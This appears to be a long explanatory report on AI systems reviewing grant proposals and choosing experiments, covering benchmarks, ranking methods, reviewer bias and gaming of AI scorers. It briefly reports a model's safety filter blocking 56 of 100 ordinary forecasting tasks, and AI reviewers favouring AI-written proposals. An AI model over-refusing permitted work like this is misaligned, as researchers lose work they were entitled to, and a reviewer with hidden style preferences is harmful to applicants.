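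For narrower questions, developers can train AI on past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models that predicted which of two AI research ideas would score higher on a benchmark, a standard test of performance. After training, small models were right 77% of the time. One of them had been right only 20% of the time before training. Guessing would give about 50%, so that low score must partly reflect unusable or inconsistent answers. Benchmarks give a clear winner within days or weeks, but most grants have no such measure, and their results can take years.

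Predicting the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences is harder. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts were right about 20% of the time, and some models did slightly better. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. They were right on 80% of those they considered most predictable and only 5% of those they considered least predictable. The models could not make this distinction. A reviewer who knows when to ask for a second opinion may be more useful to a funder than one who is right slightly more often.

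Researchers can also test an AI reviewer without treating experts' scores as the truth, such as by planting flaws in proposals to see whether it detects them. UKRI's planned retrospective trial will instead compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. It should show how many decisions AI would have changed. It can't show which decision was right for applications that UKRI rejected and AI would have funded, because in most cases nobody did the research.

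## Can AI decide which experiments to run?

A facility that gives out beam time soon learns whether each experiment produced anything, so its past proposals can be used to test an AI reviewer more quickly than past grant applications can. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, by Lijie Ding and three colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, used the records of three instruments at the laboratory's neutron source. The study covered 20 rounds of applications, called run cycles, and compared an AI ranking with the human reviewers' scores and the papers that followed.

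### Every proposal against every other

The neutron source gets more than 500 proposals per cycle. At most three experts read each one, and each expert reads up to nine, so most pairs of proposals have no reader in common. Ding and colleagues addressed this by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of proposals for the same instrument and cycle. They told the model to judge mainly scientific merit, to assume that staff had already checked feasibility, and to write out its reasoning before naming a winner or a tie.

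They turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength s such that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An algorithm then finds the strengths that make the actual results most likely. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A and C tie, which counts as half a win for each. The table shows the best-fitting strengths, scaled to add up to 1.

| Proposal | Wins | Strength | Wins the strengths predict |
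|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 + 0.82 = 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 + 0.68 = 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 |

The strengths always predict the number of wins each proposal actually had. So when every pair meets once, as at Oak Ridge, the model ranks proposals in the same order as a count of wins. The model is more useful when a tournament skips some pairs, because it then accounts for the strength of each proposal's opponents.

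Stanford Impact Labs used Elo ratings for its tournament. *CodeClash* (2025), a test of AI programmers, explains that these are based on the same Bradley–Terry model. Setting s = 10^(rating/400) turns the Bradley–Terry formula into the Elo one. However, Elo adjusts the ratings after each contest, so the order of the contests affects the final ratings, while Ding and colleagues fitted all the results at once.

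A full tournament among 40 proposals costs about $3.60, for 780 pairs at $0.0046 per comparison. Three human reviews of each proposal would cost about $6,600, if a review takes an hour and an hour is worth $55, a figure based on professors' salaries. The study's own estimate is that human review costs 346 to 823 times as much as the AI ranking, but that assumes only one review per proposal. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of proposals, but at the same price per comparison, a full tournament among the roughly 1,600 proposals that ALMA's applicants review each year would still cost only about $5,900.

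A language model may be biased toward whichever proposal comes first. Ding and colleagues do not report running each pair in both orders to check for this. Running both orders would have raised the cost for 40 proposals to about $7.

### How closely did the AI reviewer match the experts?

The rank correlation between the AI and human rankings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the cycle and instrument, with most values around 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, two rankings put about 71% of pairs of proposals in the same order, compared with 57–61% for Gemma 3 27B in the test on UKRI applications. Beam-time proposals may be easier to rank because they are two pages long and all concern the same instrument. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also given the whole proposal, while Gemma was given only part of each application.

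The study also broke ties in a way that raised the correlations. When two proposals had the same human score, Ding and colleagues put them in the AI reviewer's order, and when the AI strengths tied, they used the human scores. Tied pairs therefore always counted as agreement. If the experts had given every proposal the same score, the correlation would have been 1. The size of the effect depends on how many scores tied, which Ding and colleagues do not report. If a tenth of pairs tied and the rankings were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 55% of pairs instead of 50%. The standard method avoids this by giving tied proposals the average of their ranks.

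If neutron reviewers were as inconsistent as the ESRC's, even a perfect AI reviewer would reach a correlation of only about 0.65, so 0.6 would be surprisingly high. Either experts agree more about beam time than about grants, or the tie-breaking raised the correlation noticeably.

Ding and colleagues also report that the correlations rose to at least 0.5 once they removed the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings differed most. Removing the largest disagreements always raises the correlation, so this rise is not evidence of a good ranking. Two random rankings would have a correlation of about 0.2 after the same removal. The outliers are more useful for showing a committee which proposals to review again, as the study also suggests.

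### Did the AI reviewer's favourites produce more papers?

For each cycle, Ding and colleagues calculated how highly each ranking had placed the proposals that led to papers:

publication metric = sum of (1 − R) × papers / sum of papers

Here R is a proposal's rank from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and credit for a paper that used data from several proposals is split equally among them. A ranking that put all the productive proposals near the top would score close to 1.

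| Instrument | AI ranking | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-SANS (small-angle scattering) | 0.481 | 0.474 |
| POWGEN (powder diffraction) | 0.542 | 0.514 |

The AI ranking is no worse than the human one at finding proposals that lead to papers, as Ding and colleagues conclude, but a random order would do almost as well. The study's text defines R as (rank − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of proposals, so a random order averages exactly 0.5. A figure caption instead describes R as rank divided by N, which would raise the random average slightly, to 0.525 for 20 proposals.

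The metric varied by about 0.1 from cycle to cycle, so its average over 20 cycles would have a standard error of about 0.02. Both EQ-SANS results are indistinguishable from chance under either definition. The AI result for POWGEN is too close to 0.5 to rule out chance, but it would probably be better than chance if the random value were 0.475.

The test covers only accepted proposals, because rejected ones never got beam time. This seems to work against the human ranking, because it removes most of the differences in human scores and leaves more of the differences in AI scores. Ding and colleagues expected it to favour the human ranking, which had decided which proposals were accepted. They would be right if they had kept the ranks from the full field, but the human ranking would then have scored about 0.7 or higher on the test. They seem to have ranked the accepted proposals afresh instead.

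Paper counts miss much of an experiment's value, and Gemini may have been trained on some of the resulting papers. The study therefore gives little reason to use the AI ranking to allocate beam time. It better supports the simpler use of AI to find overlapping proposals. A program converted each proposal into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to pick out a revised resubmission and two proposals on the same topic from different teams.

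### How does an automated laboratory pick its next experiment?

An automated laboratory has robots that run experiments and a program that chooses them. A common method is Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model learns from the results so far and predicts the outcome of each untried experiment, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. A rule then weighs two reasons for running an experiment: it may beat the best result so far, and it may provide information that improves later choices. One such rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each experiment

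score = predicted result + k × uncertainty

where k sets how much weight to give to exploring. Suppose a laboratory wants the highest yield from a chemical reaction, and its best recipe so far yields 70%.

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: small change to the best recipe | 72 | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Y: untried solvent | 68 | 10 | 68 | 78 |
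| Z: similar to past failures | 50 | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The laboratory runs X if k is 0 and Y if k is 1, even though Y's predicted yield is slightly below the current best. Assuming normally distributed errors, Y has only a 42% chance of beating 70%, compared with 84% for X, but it could exceed 70% by much more. If results below 70% count as zero improvement, the average improvement is 3.1 points for Y and 2.2 for X. If Y then yields only 60%, the model lowers its predictions for other recipes with the same solvent, and the laboratory tries X next.

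Choosing which recipe to test is easier than judging proposals because the target is a single number that the laboratory can measure quickly and compare across all recipes. A bad choice uses up one run, and the result still improves the model. A funder has no common unit for comparing a cancer trial with a history of migration, and the results of the projects it funds come late or not at all.

The rule also needs realistic estimates of uncertainty, which the language models in *SciPredict* could not give. A laboratory that put such a model's stated confidence into the formula would explore in the wrong places. It would do better to estimate uncertainty from its own results.

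### Can AI direct a whole series of experiments?

When the goal is a measurable score, the best AI systems can already outperform experts at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked with the same coding system and the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor.

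Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. A run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The exact efficiency figure is uncertain because each problem had only a few expert attempts and efficiency varied greatly between problems.

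The advantage depends partly on knowing how the work will be scored. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. A second model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion, although with only four problems neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had known the scoring method, so the test can't show whether they would have done better than the models without it.

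Experts were still better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 AI solutions they examined, but the experts' solutions contained none either.

### Can AI forecast experimental results?

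An AI system that could forecast results would let a laboratory skip experiments likely to fail. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine ranked by measured outcome. In one task, 13 versions of a chemical reaction differed only in one additive, and the agents had to rank them by how much product each gave. The agents had up to eight hours, a computer and access to the web, but were not allowed to look up the answers.

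Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average rank correlation with the measured results, 0.48, but its safety filter blocked 56 of the 100 tasks based on published papers. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.43. Across all models, a typical attempt put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages don't show how well AI would do on experiments in general, because the researchers left out simple trends and near-ties and chose many of the tasks partly by how GPT-6 Astra had scored on them in a pilot.

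Another 16 tasks used unpublished experiments, so the agents could not have seen the answers. Twelve of the 13 combinations of model and settings did better than chance, but accuracy depended on what they had to predict. All 13 accurately ranked ten battery electrolytes by conductivity, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked eight electrolytes by the range of voltages each could withstand, the correlations were between −0.55 and 0.07. A laboratory would therefore have to test an AI forecaster on each property it wants to predict, even when the materials are the same.

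Running more models would help only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the published tasks, the AI rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measured results. Averaging the rankings of any number of similar models could therefore raise the correlation with the results to only about 0.46 (0.33/√0.52). Running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took nearly five times as long as at medium effort and did not improve its rankings.

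Forecasts can be more accurate in machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect a program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of them, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes in score. Under a simple statistical model, picking the proposed change with the best forecast would achieve √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from picking the best one.

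This may be too optimistic for ordinary use, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. Telling harmful changes from helpful ones is probably easier than choosing among ideas that are all meant to help. All five models also underestimated the size of large changes, which could lead a laboratory to overlook the few ideas that would help most. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

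### How do the forecasts compare with experts'?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared AI forecasts with those of specialists. They described pairs of methods, each pair from the same published paper, and asked which method had performed better on a set of tests. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search the older literature, chose correctly in 64% of the 45 pairs, compared with 49% for majority votes among five specialists.

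The difference is 29 correct answers against 22, which could plausibly be chance, though Wen and colleagues call it a large margin. When they instead used the best specialist on each topic, human accuracy rose to 60%. This comparison favors the humans, because Wen and colleagues chose those specialists by their results on the same questions.

Training on past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the full test of 1,585 pairs from about 52% to 77%. The untrained model may have had some ability to predict which ideas would work, though the researchers describe it as no better than guessing. They presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model answered correctly both times, so guessing separately each time would have scored only 25%.

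Models and experts did about equally well in *SciPredict*. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but facts the models generated themselves often lowered it. A laboratory might therefore get better forecasts by giving a model carefully chosen earlier results than by asking it to recall relevant facts itself.

### Tournaments between hypotheses

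Some AI systems that generate hypotheses also rank them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which uses several AI agents to propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in an Elo tournament. Other agents use the results to write improved versions, which enter the tournament too. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system ran longer.

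Higher ratings show that the hypotheses increasingly matched the AI judge's preferences, which does not make them more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth". *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that a tournament amplifies whatever its judge rewards.

Human experts ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research goals from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from a random order.

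Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence that the system can produce useful ideas. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this disease. Specialists picked three of those, and one worked in several types of leukaemia cell. The tests used cells, so the drugs may still fail in patients. They also don't show how good the ranking was, because specialists made the final choice and nobody tested the system's low-ranked suggestions. A trial of the ranking would have to include some low-ranked or randomly chosen drugs.

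Agreement between an AI judge and experts can also look better than it is. *Before the Action* (2026) had both judge 1,500 pairs of AI-written hypotheses and used the results to rank the models that wrote them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. But each model's position depends on many hypotheses, so errors about individual ones largely cancel out, which doesn't happen when a laboratory is deciding which hypothesis to test next.

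A system can test its top-ranked hypotheses quickly when suitable data already exist. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a biomedical system that uses a language model to compare hypotheses in pairs and selects the four with the highest Elo ratings in each round. The system then checks whether the patient data are suitable for testing the hypotheses' predictions and, if so, tests them. It also reports results that contradict the predictions, so users can see when a highly ranked hypothesis fails.

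### Do the ideas that look best turn out best?

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) report that experts' first impressions of research ideas poorly predict how the work will turn out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language models to carry out. Humans had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers. Expert reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones other experts had given the ideas beforehand.

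| | Average overall score before (1–10) | Average overall score after | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas started well ahead but lost about two points, while the human ideas lost 0.6. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. With only the idea to judge, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

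Scores given before and after running the projects were almost unrelated within each group, so the initial ranking would have helped little in choosing which ones to run. But with so few ideas, a modest real correlation of 0.3 could easily have gone undetected. The two sets of scores also came from different reviewers, whose usual disagreement would have weakened any correlation.

An AI reviewer trained to reproduce experts' first impressions would probably learn to favour the same attractive but ineffective ideas. Training on experimental results looks more promising. Wen and colleagues tested a system trained this way on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, including some written by AI. It picked the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time.

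## Whom do human reviewers favour, and whom do AI reviewers favour?

An AI reviewer that closely matches experts' scores will also reproduce any unfairness in them. The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from Sweden, where 62 men and 52 women applied for 20 medical research fellowships offered in 1995, and 16 men and four women won. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) compared the reviewers' scores with the applicants' publications, after a court ruled the scores were public documents.

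Reviewers had rated each applicant's competence from 0 to 4. Wennerås and Wold measured productivity in impact points, with each paper earning the average number of citations that a paper in its journal gets in a year. Among equally productive applicants, men scored 0.21 higher than women. Each impact point raised the score by 0.0033, so a woman needed 64 more points than a man (0.21/0.0033) to get the same score, or roughly three more papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 points, so Wennerås and Wold concluded that a woman had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to be rated equally competent.

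The ratio is so large partly because publications had so little effect on scores. In the same model, 40 impact points added only 0.13 to an applicant's score, while a tie to a committee member added 0.22, even though that member took no part in scoring the applicant.

Sandström's *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?* reports that a reanalysis reproduced the original calculations, but the gender effect largely disappeared once the model allowed for differences between committees and fields. Researchers in social medicine, for example, often published in national journals, which impact points tend not to capture. Wennerås and Wold had also adjusted for committee and field, but they assumed an impact point was worth the same in every committee and field. There were only 114 applicants across 11 committees, or about ten per committee, so a model that drops this assumption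 could miss a real effect. The 2.5 figure is therefore unreliable, but the reanalysis doesn't show that the reviewers were fair.

### Do reviewers mark down women's projects, or the women?

Larger data sets show a smaller gender gap. In *Gender differences in peer reviewed grant applications, awards, and amounts*, Schmaling and Gallo (2023) combined studies covering nearly 1.3 million applications and found that women's success rate was one percentage point lower than men's (95% confidence interval from three points lower to one point higher). In *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, Ceci and Williams (2026) argue that large studies and meta-analyses overturn many claims of bias against women in science.

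When researchers applied again, however, women's success rate was nine points lower than men's, although this estimate rests on only seven samples. Results depend on the method. Schmaling and Gallo describe two earlier analyses of the same 21 studies. The first found men 7% more likely to win a grant, and the second, which allowed for discipline, country and year, found no significant difference. Equal success rates also do not prove that reviewers are fair, because women should win more often if the women who apply have stronger proposals than the men.

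A 2014 reform in Canada let researchers separate judgements of the science from judgements of the scientist. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the country's main public funder of health research, divided its grants into two new programmes. One based 75% of the score on the proposed science, and the other based 75% on the applicant's leadership and expertise (*Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment*, 2019). *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2019) compared success rates in 23,918 applications, adjusting for age and field.

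| Programme | Women's success rate minus men's, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional grants | −0.9 | −2.0 to 0.2 |
| New, mainly judging the science | −0.9 | −3.2 to 1.4 |
| New, mainly judging the scientist | −4.0 | −6.7 to −1.3 |

Only about 16% of all applications succeeded, so a gap of four points is large. Witteman and colleagues conclude that women succeed less often because reviewers rate them less favourably as scientists, while rating their projects about as highly as men's. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The two new programmes differ by 3.1 points, but if the estimates are independent, the interval around that difference runs from about −0.4 to 6.6. The contrast with the traditional grants is slightly clearer, with an interval from about 0.2 to 6.0.

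Other studies had similar results. *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* covered 15 years at the same funder and found women 11% less likely than men to win a grant, but 25% less likely to win a personnel award. *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* describes a Dutch study in which men got better ratings than women as researchers but not for their proposals. However, in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers rated women above men when a proposal had weaknesses. Those reviewers saw only other people's reviews, so they may have rated differently from reviewers who read the application.

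A scientist can also get a lower rating because they really do have less experience, for example after a career break. Whether a funder should count that against them depends on the purpose of the grant and can't be determined from statistics.

### Race at the NIH

Between 2014 and 2016, Black applicants for the NIH's standard research grants had a success rate of 10.2%, compared with 18.5% for white applicants, according to *NIH peer review*. This relative gap of 45% fell to 25% among applicants with similar careers, institutions and fields. *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* found that publication records explained a substantial part of the gap. The gap can still be unfair, because researchers who have had less mentoring or money will usually have published less.

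*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) reports that the gap has since narrowed. It examines triage, the stage that earlier work had found to contribute most to the gap. 56.4% of white applicants' proposals reached panel discussion, compared with 43.9% of Black applicants'. Making the two groups alike in career stage, degree or institution would not have removed the difference, but giving them equal initial reviewer scores would have. These conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't test. If they hold, an AI reviewer trained on those initial scores and used for triage would perpetuate the disparity.

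In January 2025, NIH reviewers stopped scoring the investigator and the research environment from 1 to 9. They now record only whether either has gaps, which NIH hoped would limit the influence of reputation. Prakash and colleagues simulated the change with older scores and expect it to make little difference to whose applications get discussed.

Two experiments tested whether reviewers' scores depend on knowing who the applicant is. In the first, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals under invented names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, such as Latonya Jackson or Greg Murphy. The experimenters reported "little to no race or gender bias". *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that they did not check systematically whether reviewers had guessed the experiment's purpose. Because the sample included so few weak proposals, the experiment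 is also weak evidence of how reviewers treat them. *Publications as predictors* calls swapping names "a very restrictive test of bias", since race can affect a career in many ways that a name does not reveal.

The second experiment hid applicants' identities instead. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 400 NIH applications from Black scientists, 400 similar ones from white scientists and 400 chosen at random from white scientists. Three new reviewers scored each original application, and three others scored a version without names or institutions. The gap between the Black scientists' applications and the similar white scientists' applications was 0.20 standard deviations with identities shown and 0.10 with them hidden. It narrowed because white applicants' scores got worse, while Black applicants' scores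 did not change.

The main statistical test was not significant (p = 0.17), but the experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, twice the size of the change it found. Even with names removed, reviewers could also still identify the applicant or research group 22% of the time, usually a sign that the project itself revealed who they were.

The gap of 0.20 in the original applications doesn't prove bias either. To match the Black applicants' earlier scores, the researchers had picked white applicants with worse scores than the white average. Some of these applicants had probably scored badly only because their first reviewers were harsh, so they would be expected to do better with new ones. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between named and anonymous versions, because the same applications appear in both.

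An applicant's institution also influences human reviewers. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* compared four years of a young investigator award in which reviewers of the first-round letters knew who the applicants were with four years in which they did not. Anonymity reduced the advantage of applicants from prestigious institutions. Neither system showed any sign of gender bias.

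### AI reviewers prefer AI-written proposals

AI reviewers can also have a preference that human reviewers lack. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues), experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic wrote a one-page proposal, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another. Four physicists and two newer AI models then scored all 32 proposals from 1 to 5, with the authors' identities hidden.

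The physicists gave human-written proposals an average score of 3.52 and AI-written ones 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 gave averages of 3.59 and 4.47 respectively, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave 3.47 and 4.41. If the scores follow a bell curve, either AI reviewer would score a random AI-written proposal above a random human-written one about nine times in ten.

The models in this study did not show self-preference, the tendency to favour their own work. Both gave their highest average score to ChatGPT's proposals, which the physicists liked least. Claude Opus 4.8 rated an earlier Claude's proposals lowest among those by the three AI writers.

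One possible explanation is that the AI reviewers followed the scoring guide more literally. Full marks for clarity required a plan in coherent phases, and full marks for resources required a precise list of data, software and computing needs. AI-written proposals usually had five tidy phases and long lists of tools. The table shows how many more points each reviewer gave the AI-written proposals on each part of the guide.

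| Part of the scoring guide | Physicists | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 0.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Suitable methods | −0.26 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Resources and tools | 0.17 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.07 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The AI reviewers' preference for AI-written proposals was nearly twice as strong on structure and resources as on the other two parts, which fits this explanation. But they also rated the AI-written methods higher, while the physicists slightly preferred the human-written ones, so the scoring guide is probably only part of the reason. Applicants could exploit the preference whatever its cause.

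Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT fix spelling and grammar in the human-written proposals, but the AI reviewers still scored them about a point lower than the AI-written ones. Both AI reviewers also correctly identified every proposal as human-written or AI-written, while the physicists were right 72% of the time for human-written proposals and 79% for AI-written ones. The preference was just as strong when an OpenAI model scored all the proposals before being asked about authorship, so the question did not cause it.

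The sample was small, but the AI reviewers preferred the AI-written versions in all eight projects, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The same gap might not appear in a real competition. The students and postdocs had no grant to win, and one of their proposals received only 2.4 from the physicists. The proposals were also a single page, and every version of a project shared the same idea, so the versions did not differ in novelty. In a full application, a strong idea or a detailed argument might outweigh style.

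### What about names, countries and controversial subjects?

Much less is known about how AI reviewers treat different groups of applicants. The UK test gave the models almost no information about applicants, and Sandström and Thelwall removed personal details from the Swedish applications, which came from the fellowship programme where Wennerås and Wold had reported bias. Neither study could therefore show whether an applicant's name or university changes an AI score. Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues, who ran the UK test, warn that language models have biases. They cite a 2025 study by Thelwall and Kurt of whether an article's age, country, length or field affects ChatGPT's judgement of it.

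Sandström and Thelwall acknowledge that translation may have influenced the scores in the Swedish test, where Gemma 3 27B scored proposals that it had translated itself. If Gemma also favours AI-written text, the translated proposals had an unfair advantage over those written in English. A funder that accepts proposals in several languages would face the same problem if it used AI to translate them.

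Leaving out the applicant's name and CV seems a sensible precaution, since the Canadian results suggest that the gender gap arises mainly when reviewers judge the person. But the proposal itself may still reveal who is applying, for example by mentioning a rare instrument or citing the applicant's own papers. Such clues let reviewers in the NIH experiment identify some of the applicants. It is uncertain whether AI models pick up on them. Sandström and Thelwall note that models rarely answer even basic questions about individual journal articles correctly.

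The subject of a proposal cannot be hidden. Thelwall and his co-authors on the UK test worry that a company's political priorities, or its model's training text, could affect scores for research on sensitive topics such as gender identity. People outside science could then influence which research gets funded. This is a concern rather than a measured effect. Human reviewers have political views too, but a funder can balance them by choosing reviewers with different views. It can't do this if it uses one model for every proposal.

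### Why one model is different from many biased people

Suppose a proposal deserves 6 out of 10. Five human reviewers with different tastes score it, and so does an AI reviewer that tends to mark down proposals written in an unusual style. The funder runs the AI reviewer five times and averages its scores.

| | Scores | Average error of a single score | Average score | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
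| Five reviewers | 4, 7, 6, 5, 7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Five runs of one AI reviewer | 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

A single AI score is as accurate as a single human one here. Averaging human scores improves accuracy because some reviewers are too harsh and others too generous. Averaging AI scores smooths out the differences between runs but doesn't remove the penalty for unusual style.

More generally, if single scores have errors with a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of c, then the average of k scores has an error with a standard deviation of

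σ × √(c + (1 − c)/k)

With five independent reviewers, c is 0 and the error falls to 0.45σ. If c is 0.8, as it might be for repeated runs of one model, five runs still have an error of 0.92σ, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 0.89σ. Human reviewers are not fully independent either. If c were 0.2 for them, five reviewers would have an error of 0.60σ.

The AI reviewer also repeats its mistake on every proposal written in the same style. A human reviewer who dislikes that style reads only a few of the proposals, so other applicants who write that way get a different reviewer.

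The problem grows if several funders use the same model. An applicant who sends a proposal to four funders, each with a 20% success rate, has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of winning at least one grant if the funders decide independently. If all four follow the same AI ranking and always reach the same decision, the chance is only 20%. The funders still make as many awards as before, but to the same proposals, so an applicant whose proposal the model wrongly ranks low is rejected by all four.

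Real funders would have different criteria and applicants, so their decisions would not match perfectly. But using models from different companies may not make those decisions much more varied. In Liu's study, both main AI reviewers and the two other models tested favoured AI-written proposals. In the Swedish test, AI models agreed more with one another than with the experts.

### Is a machine's bias easier to correct?

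A funder can test an AI reviewer for bias by changing one detail of a proposal, such as the applicant's name, and having the model score both versions many times. This would be impractical with human reviewers. Nakamura and colleagues used 7,155 human reviews and still could not precisely measure the effect of hiding applicants' identities. Preparing and checking each anonymous application took four to twelve hours. If the funder finds a bias in the AI reviewer, it can apply a single correction to every proposal, whereas the NIH has to change the habits of thousands of reviewers.

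This advantage is greatest for simple biases that someone has thought to look for. Self-preference is harder to correct, because subtracting a point from every AI-written proposal would require knowing which ones they are, and many applicants write some sections themselves and use AI for others. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised all 24 AI-written proposals. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 67% of them, but still scored the AI-written proposals about half a point above the human-written ones. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether the preference persists when the model is told to ignore style.

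Measuring a gap also doesn't show how much of it is unfair. If an AI reviewer gave lower scores to applicants from poorer universities, the funder would have to decide whether that reflected prejudice or a real lack of equipment. Researchers face the same difficulty with publication records at NIH. A correction based on average scores could make two groups equal overall but leave many applicants in the wrong order. The funder would also have to repeat its tests whenever the company updated the model, because a new version could have different biases.

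Outsiders need access to review records to check for bias. Wennerås and Wold could study the Swedish reviewers only because a court made the council release its scores. An AI reviewer will be just as hard to examine if the funder keeps its scores and instructions secret.

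## What happens when applicants write for the AI reviewer?

A funder that publishes its AI reviewer's instructions lets outsiders check them for bias, but it also shows applicants how to score well. The scores can then become less useful even if nobody lies. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people gain by scoring well on it.

### A worked model

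Suppose each proposal's score is the sum of its merit, with a variance of 1, and random noise, with a variance of 3. The correlation between score and merit is then

1 / √(1 + 3) = 0.5

Now suppose that applicants also differ in how well they please the scorer. If this skill has nothing to do with merit and adds a variance of 2 to the scores, the correlation falls to

1 / √(1 + 3 + 2) = 0.41

The formula for a ranking's gain over a lottery now gives 0.57 standard deviations of merit for funding the top 20%, instead of 0.70. The funder still does better than chance, but it also selects for skill at pleasing the scorer, which it doesn't want. The average winner is 0.81 standard deviations above average in that skill, compared with 0.57 in merit.

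Tailoring a proposal to the AI reviewer does the most harm when some applicants are good at it and others can't or won't do it. If tailoring added the same number of points to every proposal, the ranking would not change, and applicants would only have wasted their time.

Running the AI reviewer more times would reduce only the noise, so the correlation could not rise above 1/√(1 + 2), or 0.58. Several human reviewers with different tastes are harder to please, because a style that appeals to one may annoy another.

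### Good writing used to take effort

Scores can also lose value even if no one tries to please an AI reviewer. A clear, specific proposal used to take time and a good grasp of the subject, so reviewers could treat it as a sign of a capable researcher. Economists call such a sign a costly signal. AI now lets anyone write such a proposal with little effort.

The table repeats the calculation with writing quality in place of skill at pleasing the scorer.

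| How writing quality relates to merit | Correlation of score with merit | Gain from funding the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Better researchers write better (correlation 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| AI makes everyone write equally well | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Writing still varies but is unrelated to merit | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Weaker projects get more polish (correlation −0.3) | 0.25 | 0.36 |

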